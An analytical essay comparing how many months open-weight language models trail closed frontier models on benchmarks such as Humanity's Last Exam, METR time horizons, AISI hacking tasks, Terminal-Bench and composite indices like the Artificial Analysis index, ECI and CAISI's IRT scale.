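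In April 2026, the three leading open-weight models, Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored between 34% and 36% on Humanity's Last Exam, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). GPT-5.5 was 8 to 10 points ahead. Artificial Analysis also reports that Claude Fable 5, released about seven weeks after GPT-5.5, scored 55.5%. If the frontier can gain more than 11 points in seven weeks, a 10-point gap could easily be a lag of only a few months.

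The gap looks much wider on HLE-Diamond, the revised version of the exam that Artificial Analysis added to its index in October. IT之家 reports a score of 37% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet out, and 68% for the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5. The closed model's odds of a right answer were 3.6 times the open model's. In April, GPT-5.5's odds were about 1.5 times those of the leading open models.

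Some of that increase may come from the change in questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes HLE-Diamond as a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions and warns against comparing its scores with those on the older exam. The new set includes 272 questions with images, a type Artificial Analysis had previously left out. A model that can't accept images gets only the text of those questions, but they still count towards its score. That puts V4 Pro at a disadvantage, but probably not K3.1 Pro, since its predecessor K3 accepts images.

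It is also unclear whether missing facts explain the gap. Half of the HLE-Diamond questions test knowledge and half test reasoning, and the 37% and 68% scores are averages over both. K3.1 Pro did almost as badly on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research tasks on a computer, scoring 34% to GPT-6 Astra's 63%. But it came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests more general computer work.

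The lag isn't consistently shorter in mathematics either. V4 Pro kept up with the frontier on school competition problems, but K3 was at least seven months behind on FrontierMath. A lag of seven or eight months on Humanity's Last Exam would therefore not be unusual for a large open model.

The popular claim of a lag of a year or more is thus well supported only for recall in single-card models. To test it for the largest open models, Artificial Analysis could run HLE-Diamond on older frontier models and report the knowledge half separately. The open model K3.1 Pro would be more than a year behind if GPT-5 matched it on that half, and about six months behind if GPT-5.5 was the first model to match it.

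## Is the lag longer on long tasks done without supervision?

On some long tasks, the largest open models trail the frontier by more than they do on exam questions, but the measured lags are still under a year. A longer lag for open models is plausible because an AI agent working alone has to plan, use its tools properly and catch its own mistakes, and one bad decision early on can ruin everything after it.

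### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do its tasks, and treats the time they take as the length of each task, though it has to estimate the time for some tasks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

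When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can run unattended for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

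The tasks mostly involve programming, machine learning and security. They come with clear instructions, and a program can score the results. METR found that agents do worse on messier work, so the time horizon is only a rough guide to how they perform on long jobs in general.

### Turning horizons into months

Horizons at the frontier have grown exponentially, which means that they take a roughly constant time to double. The lag is that time multiplied by the number of doublings between the two models:

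lag = doubling time × log₂(frontier's horizon ÷ open model's horizon)

A frontier model with four times the open model's horizon is two doublings ahead.

Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November 2025, had a horizon of 58 minutes. The best closed model METR had measured by then was GPT-5, at 138 minutes. The ratio is 2.4, or 1.25 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives several doubling times for the tasks in use at that point, including 196 days since 2019 and 109 days since 2024:

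1.25 doublings × 196 days = 245 days, or 8.0 months

1.25 doublings × 109 days = 136 days, or 4.5 months

The shorter doubling time is closer to the frontier's actual speed in 2025. But the formula assumes that the frontier rises a little every day, and GPT-5 was already three months old when K2 Thinking came out. Adding those three months to the 4.5 gives 7.5 months. The longer doubling time gives a similar answer only because its errors happen to cancel.

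The formula is least reliable just after a big release. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 18 days after K2 Thinking and had a horizon of 289 minutes, five times K2 Thinking's. At 196 days per doubling, that gap raises the estimated lag to 14.9 months. But K2 Thinking had roughly matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nine months old at the time, so a lag of "over a year" can come from the formula alone.

### METR's results for open models

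In mid-2025, METR tested several DeepSeek and Qwen models and concluded that the latest DeepSeek models were similar to frontier models from late 2024. The table applies the threshold-crossing rule to METR's horizons and adds K2 Thinking.

| Open-weight model | Released | Horizon (minutes) | First closed model at that level | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 18.2 |
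| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 27 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek R1, updated | May 2025 | 31 | o1, December 2024 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 | o3, April 2025 | 6.7 |

K2 Thinking's lag could just as well be 8.4 months, counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 54 minutes in the same data, four minutes less than K2 Thinking, and a commenter on *How far behind are open models*, the WeirdML team's study, treats the two models as level. On METR's newer set of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 60 minutes, which would put it just ahead of K2 Thinking. But METR's published data for that set include no Chinese models, so K2 Thinking has no published score to compare.

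A difference of a few minutes means little because time horizons are imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 28 to 89 minutes. METR (2026) also stressed this imprecision, citing Opus 4.5, whose interval ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours. Some of this error cancels when two models attempt the same tasks. But *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the frontier was moving in 2025, and warns against drawing conclusions about open and closed models from so few.

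METR may also have underestimated the open models. It spent only about one working day trying to get the best performance from each DeepSeek and Qwen model, less than it had spent on some earlier models.

K2 Thinking looked better on other agentic tests. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* reports that the model came within one point of GPT-5 on an agentic index. GPT-5 was then three months old, so a match would have meant a three-month lag, less than half the lag on METR's tasks.

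### Mozilla's 4.4 months

In September 2026, Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, published a much shorter estimate. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and put the gap between open and closed models at around 4.4 months. Mozilla calculated that horizons were doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

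Those doubling times account for most of the difference between the two estimates. At Mozilla's rates, open models gain as much in one month as closed models do in 1.4, so the lag shrinks by about 0.4 months every month. If the lag was 4.4 months on 1 September 2026, when Mozilla's data end, it was about 8.4 months when K2 Thinking came out, the same as that model's lag behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two estimates can therefore agree about 2025, but it is unclear whether open models kept up the faster pace afterwards.

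METR's data are of little help here. Its log of updates up to May 2026 lists no open model after K2 Thinking. Unless Mozilla had later measurements, its 2026 trend for open models is an extrapolation.

The pace also depends heavily on where the trend starts. Between Qwen2-72B in June 2024 and K2 Thinking, the best open model's horizon doubled every 3.6 months. When the trend starts from R1 in January 2025, the horizon doubled every 8.6 months, which is slower than the frontier. Open models made most of their fast progress while catching up, a period that ended with R1.

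The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. On METR's newer set, the frontier's horizon has doubled every 4.3 months (131 days) since 2023. Mozilla's doubling time for open models, 3.9 months, is hardly faster, so the lag would barely shrink.

Mozilla has an interest in the result because it campaigns for open models. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, described the report as partly advocacy, and Mozilla announced the first edition in July by claiming that "open models are no longer playing catch-up". But Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, notes that the same edition conceded that closed models still led on reasoning and complex agentic work, which Mozilla had little reason to invent.

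### Short and long hacking tasks

Comparing short and long tasks in the same field better tests whether length itself increases the lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* allows this comparison for hacking. Each short task tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. The long tasks are attacks on simulated networks. One attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

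For both open models, the lag was at least two months longer on the simulated networks, which were the longer tasks, than on the short tasks. GLM-5.2 trailed by about four months on the short tasks and almost seven on the networks. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by about five months on the short tasks. Its lag on the networks was at least about seven months, because it did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier in hacking.

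AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. When a model gets stuck, AISI also can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan, and only the second would be a weakness specific to long tasks. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its set-up for them. It also warns against applying the results to other fields.

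Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, which is close to AISI's figure for long tasks. Lyptus Research measured time horizons for hacking on 291 tasks and found that open models were about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

### Terminal-Bench, from near the bottom to the top

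Successive versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, have given very different impressions of open models. In vals.ai tests cited by Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 almost matched Claude Opus 4.7 on version 2.1 and trailed Opus 4.8 by about four points.

Terminal-Bench 3.0 has harder tasks, many of which take longer. Terminal-Bench reports scores of 5.1% for GLM-5.2, 21.1% for Opus 4.8 and 34.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 grew from about four points to 16.

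A harder test separates models with similar high scores, and on version 3.0 GLM-5.2 fell further than closed models that had done about as well on version 2.1. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 scored about 75% on version 2.1 and more than 14% on version 3.0. GLM-5.2 also did poorly on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test.

None of these results can be converted into months of lag. GLM-5.2 had the lowest score in Terminal-Bench's chart, so the chart contains no older closed model with a similar score. Opus 4.8 scored much higher but was less than three weeks older.

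Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the open developer Moonshot, first at 67.2%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that Moonshot launched the model without its weights and promised to release them by 4 November.

Version 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so a two-point lead amounts to little more than one task. AnotherWrapper's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), which collects published scores, ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first on 24 November, with 70.6%. K3.1 Pro may not be the best model on this test, but its lag is close to zero.

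Terminal-Bench also removed eight tasks and fixed 19 between versions, so the rise from GLM-5.2's 5% to K3.1 Pro's 67% is not all due to progress by open developers.

K3.1 Pro did much worse on sudo L7, a programming test that depends more on judgement. The agent has to find its way around an unfamiliar system, choose a design and notice when working code would still be a mistake to release. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists K3.1 Pro at 16.7% on the 60 tasks, against 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 31.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a closed model, scored 16.1%, so this weakness isn't limited to open models.

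### Office work

Lags on office tasks have been short. Kimi K3 was 1.2 months behind Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, with a gap of 31 rating points.

The gap was wider on another set of professional tasks. NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, a summary of Mozilla's report, puts Fable 5 92 rating points ahead of K3. If the ratings work like Arena's, judges would prefer Fable 5's work 63% of the time, compared with 54% on AA-Briefcase. Fable 5 came out 1.2 months before K3, so K3's lag on these tasks is at least that long, but the rating gap doesn't show how much longer it might be.

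### The software around the model

An agentic test measures a model together with its harness, or scaffold, which is the software that passes the model instructions, runs its commands and shows it the results. The same model can score differently in different harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 4.7 scored 69.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and 66.1% in Terminus 2, a harness from the Terminal-Bench team. GLM-5.1 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, which is 11 points behind Opus 4.7 in the same harness but only about seven behind Opus 4.7's score in Terminus 2.

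A model doesn't always score highest in its developer's own harness. Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.3% in Google's Gemini CLI and 74.4% in Terminus 2. Artificial Analysis has moved its Terminal-Bench runs from Terminus 2 to a minimal harness designed to work with any model, according to The Code.

The effect on METR's horizons seems smaller. When METR changed its evaluation software, o3's horizon on the same tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes. At 109 days per doubling, that drop equals about one month of progress. According to a comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR had also tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in place of its own scaffolds and found no significant difference.

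### How many tokens an agent may use

The token budget can matter more than the harness. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, an increase of 1.8 doublings. Lyptus estimated that horizons in hacking had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget raised the horizon by as much as about ten months of progress. This is longer than the lag the study found for open models.

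The same token limit can hold back one model much more than another, because some models, such as K2 Thinking, use many more tokens than their rivals. METR gave the two versions of R1 eight million tokens per attempt and the other DeepSeek and Qwen models two million. It expected a larger budget to help only Qwen2.5-72B. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* notes, however, that higher effort settings on Terminal-Bench 4.0 use far more tokens without a proportional gain.

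A user could also spend a larger budget on repeated attempts. *louismegatron's shortform* calculated from METR's data that two tries with a cheap Chinese model would usually match one try with a leading American model, assuming each attempt had an independent chance of success. After readers objected, louismegatron looked at the individual tasks and found that beyond a certain length K2 Thinking almost always failed, while the closed models sometimes succeeded. Repeated attempts can help with tasks that a model sometimes completes, if someone can tell which attempt worked.

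Context length, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is another limit. A run of several million tokens is too long for most models to hold, so the harness has to drop or summarise earlier steps. If it drops the wrong one, the agent may repeat a mistake. NeuronFeed's summary ranks closed models ahead on long-context work, which would help them on tasks like these.

This limit is much tighter on a home computer. At the rate Epoch AI estimated for long replies, 100,000 tokens would need about 75 gibibytes of working memory, more than twice what an RTX 5090 has available. An agent running on a single card therefore usually has less context than the same model would have in a data centre.

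### Could the lag still be a year?

The largest open-weight models are unlikely to lag by a year or more on agentic work. Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks that take experts 8 to 12 hours. At METR's recent rate of one doubling every 131 days, that length grows about sevenfold in a year, so a year's lag would leave the best open model able to handle tasks of only 70 to 105 minutes. The open model K2 Thinking had already reached 58 minutes in November 2025.

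Even if open models had kept to their slow pace after R1, their best horizon would have been about two hours by September 2026, which would put them 8 to 11 months behind the frontier. K3's results in office work suggest that they have done better.

METR could give a firmer answer by testing K3 and K3.1 Pro. It would also need harder tasks to measure frontier models, because it considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable on its current task set.

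A lag of a year is more plausible for models that fit on a single graphics card, but there is little direct evidence. None of the open models METR lists is that small. One programmer who commented on the WeirdML team's study uses both Claude Opus 4.6 and the single-card model Qwen3.6 27B. They find that the smaller model automates a lot of boring work but needs tight supervision. They sometimes prefer it because supervising it forces them to keep understanding their own code.

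## Why do combined indices disagree about the same model?

When DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026, it was two months behind the best closed models on one combined index and more than eight months behind on another. The table gives the lag at release, in months, for V4 Pro and two later open models.

| Open-weight model | Artificial Analysis index | ECI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2.2 | 8.5 | About 8 |
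| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 | 6.9 | About 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 | 4.4 | No overall figure |

The Artificial Analysis lags come from yaroslavvb for the first two models and from scaling01 for K3. The ECI lags apply the threshold-crossing rule to Epoch AI's scores of September 2026. (Epoch AI's own four-month average is shorter, partly because it counts near-ties as catching up.)

The ECI and CAISI columns nearly agree. On both scales, V4 Pro is close to GPT-5 from August 2025 and to GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's cheap models. The Artificial Analysis index differs from both. On that index, V4 Pro was closer to the frontier at release than GLM-5.2 was, while the other two methods put GLM-5.2 closer.

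A threshold-crossing lag depends only on how an index orders the models. Stretching or squeezing the scale changes the score gap, but it can't change which closed model was the first to score higher. So these indices must rank the models differently. V4 Pro beats every closed model released before mid-February 2026 in yaroslavvb's data, but falls just short of GPT-5 on the ECI.

### Averaging chosen tests

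The Artificial Analysis index is the simplest of the three. Artificial Analysis picks a set of tests, gives each one a weight, and adds up the weighted scores. The lags in the table come from version 4.1, which gave 34% of the weight to agent tests, 24% each to coding and scientific reasoning, and 18% to general tests. The largest weight for a single test, 20%, went to GDPval-AA (Artificial Analysis, June 2026), a set of professional tasks in which the model has to produce finished files.

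Some tests don't produce a percentage, so Artificial Analysis converts their results into one with its own formula. AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects, gives each model a rating like a chess player's. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000. A rating of 1,500 therefore counts as 50%, which adds 7.5 points to the index at Briefcase's current weight of 15%.

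The weights can give a model points for declining to answer. In the current version, 5% of the index rewards a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall. MiniCPM5-1B, the phone-sized model that declined nearly every question, had a hallucination rate of 1%. If it behaves the same way on the current questions, it would get almost five points. V4 Pro, with a rate of 94%, would get 0.3. Another 10% of the index rewards correct answers on the same test, which reduces this effect.

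scaling01 has two objections to this method. Somebody chose the tests and weights by hand, and the average takes no account of how hard each test is. If two tests have the same weight, five extra percentage points on a test that every leading model nearly passes count as much as five on a test where they all struggle.

### Fitting an ability to the scores

The other two indices use item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing. When students sit different exams, a mark of 70% on a hard exam may be better than 80% on an easy one. IRT estimates the students' abilities and the exams' difficulties together by finding the values that best explain all the marks.

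Epoch AI set out its version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has one ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar ability. Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150, but one has a slope of 0.1 and the other 0.4. Models with abilities of 145 and 155 should score 38% and 62% on the first benchmark, and 12% and 88% on the second. The steeper benchmark separates the models much more clearly, so it has more influence on their estimated abilities.

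A computer then adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds that Epoch uses Bayesian statistics to work out how uncertain each estimate is. Models don't have to be tested on every benchmark. Two models that share no benchmarks can still be placed on the same scale if enough other models have been tested on both sets.

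The fitted scores have no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI says that only comparisons between scores are meaningful, and that ten points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Ten points on the Artificial Analysis index may not, because that index stops at 100.

### A 460-point lead on CAISI's scale

CAISI works with single questions instead of whole benchmarks. In CAISI's model, a question has a difficulty δ, a language model has an ability θ, and there is no slope:

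chance of success = σ(θ − δ)

CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. The fit weights CAISI's five fields equally, and weights the benchmarks within each field equally.

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. This is the scale Arena uses for its ratings, except that the model's opponent is now a question. GPT-5.5, which came out a day before V4 Pro, has 1,260 points to V4 Pro's 800:

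odds multiplier = 10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a question are about 14 times V4 Pro's. Where V4 Pro has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 61% chance; 50% becomes 93%, and 90% becomes 99%. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, so if the errors are independent, the true multiplier is probably between 11 and 18.

The gap looks smaller on a whole test because tests mix easy and hard questions. If V4 Pro had a 5% chance of answering correctly on a third of the questions, a 50% chance on another third, and a 95% chance on the rest, it would score 50% overall, and GPT-5.5 would score about 79%. CAISI's real results are similar, with V4 Pro scoring 44% against 78% on PortBench and 46% against 79% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

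On FrontierScience, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, which is harder to reconcile with a 460-point lead. With that lead, the scores would be this close only if nearly all the questions were either very easy or very hard for both models. It seems more likely that GPT-5.5's lead is smaller than 460 points in science and larger in some other fields.

By the same numbers, frontier American models gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, if GPT-5 was at about V4 Pro's level. At that rate, their odds of answering a given question correctly rose tenfold in a little over seven months.

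### Two months in one subject, twelve in another

No method of combining tests can avoid the choice of what to include. Take an imaginary open model that is 2 months behind in mathematics and 12 months behind in agentic work, and suppose the frontier rises by one point a month in both. With equal weights, the index lag is the plain average:

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 7 months

If mathematics has 80% of the weight, the same model is only four months behind:

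0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 months

Nothing about the model has changed. Both figures are correct for their index, and neither is the model's lag in either subject.

A model's lag on a combined index depends on how fast frontier scores rise in each subject, as well as on the index's published weights. Suppose the frontier still gains one point a month in mathematics but now gains three in agentic work. If the model's lag in each subject stays the same, it is now 2 points behind in mathematics and 36 behind in agentic work. With equal weights, the average gap is 19 points and the frontier's index score rises two points a month, so the combined lag is 9.5 months, up from seven.

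In effect, each test influences the estimated lag in proportion to its weight multiplied by how fast frontier scores on it are rising. A saturated test may have a tenth of the weight but almost no effect on the lag, because frontier scores on it have stopped rising. When the index's owner replaces it with a hard new test on which scores are climbing, that tenth of the weight starts to affect the lag.

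IRT removes the hand-picked weights, but the choice of benchmarks still affects how much each skill counts. If eight of ten benchmarks were about mathematics, the fitted ability would mostly be mathematical ability. CAISI prevents this by weighting fields equally, though that still requires deciding what counts as a field.

This probably explains much of K3's longer lag on the ECI. An early estimate by scaling01 used K3's results on school and research mathematics, science questions, factual recall, Humanity's Last Exam and chess puzzles. Only two of the benchmarks, PostTrainBench and APEX-Agents, tested agentic work. In contrast, agents and coding made up 58% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index at the time. K3 was excellent at office work and poor at research mathematics, so the two indices were likely to disagree.

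### Does one ability fit the data?

The ECI formula assumes that a single number can predict a model's score on every benchmark. This simple assumption works better than one might expect.

Before Epoch AI had tested K3, scaling01 predicted its ECI from its Artificial Analysis score alone. Accounting for that index's maximum score cut the average prediction error by 37%. The prediction for K3 was 158.3, close to the 157.3 that Epoch AI later reported, even though the two organisations use different tests and calculate their scores differently.

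The ECI can also be checked against METR's time horizons. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five ECI points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. The frontier has been gaining about 14 points a year, which would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. METR's own estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, which is also 4.3 months.

Any two measures that rise steadily over the same years will correlate. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* rated models on many separate abilities and found consistent, nearly always linear progress on every one it could observe. Its tests were text-only and included no agentic work, and it had too few very hard questions to measure the best models well. If all abilities improve together, a single score per model will fit several years of results very well, even if models released in the same month have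 quite different strengths.

Lags depend on differences between models of about the same age. Meta's LLaMA-7B, from February 2023, has an ECI of 96, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has 162, a range of 66 points. At the frontier's usual speed, the difference between a lag of 1.2 months and one of 4.4 months is less than four points. An index can therefore explain nearly all the variation in three years of scores and still be off by four points for a particular model in a particular subject.

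CAISI's estimate of how far GLM-5.2 lags the frontier depends on which abilities are compared. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2 overall, which gives a lag of 6.1 months, but to Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking alone, which gives 4.3 months. A single measure of overall ability is a reasonable summary of GLM-5.2, but someone worried about hacking would want the 4.3-month figure.

### Why did the gap grow from 3 points to 12 in October?

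Artificial Analysis released nine versions of its index in 2026, counting small corrections. The biggest change came with version 5 in late October. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3. IT之家 reports that the gap was 12 points on version 5, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46.

The most obvious possible explanation is that indices differ in how much they rely on private tests. Artificial Analysis said in September, when it introduced version 4.2 of its index, that it was adding private test sets to prevent gaming. Tests with private questions or answers rose from 40% of the index's weight to 45% in version 4.3, according to The Code, and then to 60% in version 5. IT之家 interprets the wider gap as a sign that the change removed score inflation caused by practice on public questions.

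But Artificial Analysis changed a lot else at the same time. The table compares the weights in Artificial Analysis' version history.

| Test | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA (tasks across business apps) | 5% | 5% |
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | 10% | – |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 10% | 5% |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 5% | – |
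| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 10% | 10% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 10% | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | – | 15% |
| CritPt (research physics) | 10% | 10%, hard subset |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 10%, as HLE-Diamond |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 15% | 15%, revised |

Half the weight in version 5 is on tests that are new to the index or replace an earlier version of the same test, not counting the revised AA-Omniscience. Tests in which the model works as an agent also grew from 40% of the index in version 4.3 to 60% in version 5.

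IT之家 reports the most obvious gaps on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, and Artificial Analysis lists neither as private. Opus 5.5 beat K3.1 Pro by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, which has a weight of 10%, so that test accounts for about 3 of the 12 points, as much as the entire gap on the old version. If Opus 5.5 did as well as the leading model on Terminal-Bench-Science, that test could account for up to 4.4 more. So more than half of the gap may come from tests whose questions are public.

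The extra private weight matches the 15% given to FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the company Cognition. The benchmark has 132 tasks from real open-source projects and judges whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's changes, whereas older tests only check that the code runs. One serious fault means a score of zero. K3.1 Pro scored 25.5%. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of two closed models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Opus 5.5 came first, so FrontierCode must have contributed to the gap too, but open models don't do very badly on it.

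Artificial Analysis could isolate the effect of secrecy by computing the gap separately on the private and public parts of version 5. Repeating this for version 4.3 with the same two models would help.

When version 5 appeared, Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights, so the best downloadable model was 26 points behind Opus 5.5. The gap fell to 12 points when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, assuming no closed model had overtaken Opus 5.5 by then.

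The 12-point gap also holds only when Opus 5.5 runs at its highest effort setting. Between its lowest and highest settings, its score rises by 23 points and its cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. At the lowest setting, it would score about 35, well below K3.1 Pro.

### Raschka's tracker

Those 12 points are hard to convert into months because too few older models have scores on version 5. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka keeps an online catalogue of language-model designs with their index scores. At the start of November, only 15 of its 110 entries had version 5 scores (Raschka 2026, *AA Intelligence Index*). He stores scores from different versions separately because a change between versions may come from the tests rather than the model.

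Running every old model on the newest version wouldn't fully solve this either. yaroslavvb applied version 4.1 to models of all dates and warns that 2023 models score so low on its hard tests that their ranking is mostly noise.

Artificial Analysis introduced its Progress Index in October to deal with this problem. It covers models released since November 2022 and borrows from the ECI's design, according to IT之家. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an IRT estimate of general ability across the company's evaluations.

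Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates the lag on this index in the same way as yaroslavvb, counting from the day each model's weights became public. The lags of several leading models were roughly two to six months:

| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
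| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag in the table, although it was 12 points behind on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. It matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then about two months old. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, lagged about three months more than K3.1 Pro when it came out on 1 December.

For R1, the 130 days are the same as the lag behind o1-preview on several single tests. For Llama 3.1 405B, Raschka's lag of 71 days is more than twice the 1.1 months on the ECI, but this difference comes from a tiny gap in ECI scores. GPT-4o was released 71 days before Llama. Llama beat it by 0.2 points on the ECI, so the ECI lag was measured from the next closed model up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Llama had scored a quarter of a point lower, the ECI lag would also have been 71 days.

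### Kimi K3 on three indices

K3's lags look more consistent once they all start from its announcement on 16 July.

| Index | First closed model at K3's level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 1.2 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Probably GPT-5.5, 23 April | 2.8 |
| ECI | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 4.4 |

The figure for the Progress Index is shorter than Raschka's 95 days because Raschka counts back from the release of the weights, eleven days after the announcement. Ninety-five days before that release was 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Matching K3 to the closest weaker model instead gives scaling01's upper figures, 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index and 5.3 months on the ECI. The forward-looking estimates range from about 8.6 to 11 months.

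The two main indices give K3 similar scores, as scaling01's prediction showed, but they differ on the closed models it is compared with. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that K3 was third on the Intelligence Index at its launch, with 57 points, behind Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. That put it above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are both slightly ahead of K3 on the ECI.

Part of the difference may come from which models each index includes. The ECI includes the Pro versions of OpenAI's models, which are slower and more expensive than the ordinary ones. Without them, the first closed model to score above K3 on the ECI is GPT-5.5, and K3's lag drops from 4.4 months to 2.8, the same to the day as on the Progress Index.

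Statistical error is another source of disagreement. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would put K3 7.1 months behind at the lower end and 2.8 months behind at the upper end. Shared errors make this range somewhat too wide. Even the upper end gives a longer lag than the 1.2 months on the Intelligence Index.

Disagreements like these grow when analysts extend the trends. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. In *Prediction*, a post about the lag on the Artificial Analysis index, Dborin forecast that a frontier open model would come out on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open model, K3.1 Pro, matched the level closed models had reached 93 days earlier.

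## Which measure best predicts usefulness in real work?

No measure has been shown to be the best predictor of usefulness in real work. Researchers have rarely compared benchmark scores with work that people accepted, paid for or kept using, and almost all the models in those comparisons were closed. The evidence counts against a few strong claims, such as the claim that ten more points on a coding test will mean noticeably more finished code. It doesn't show whether open models are further behind the frontier in real work than on tests.

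### What counts as useful

The simplest measure of a model's usefulness is whether the person who asked for the work accepts the result, as when a client pays for a floor plan. Acceptance is easy to count, but it doesn't measure the time the client spent explaining the task and correcting the work.

Time saved accounts for that effort, and it can be negative. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) mentions a METR trial from early 2025 in which AI slowed open-source developers down. The best models could then already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-Bench Verified problems on their own.

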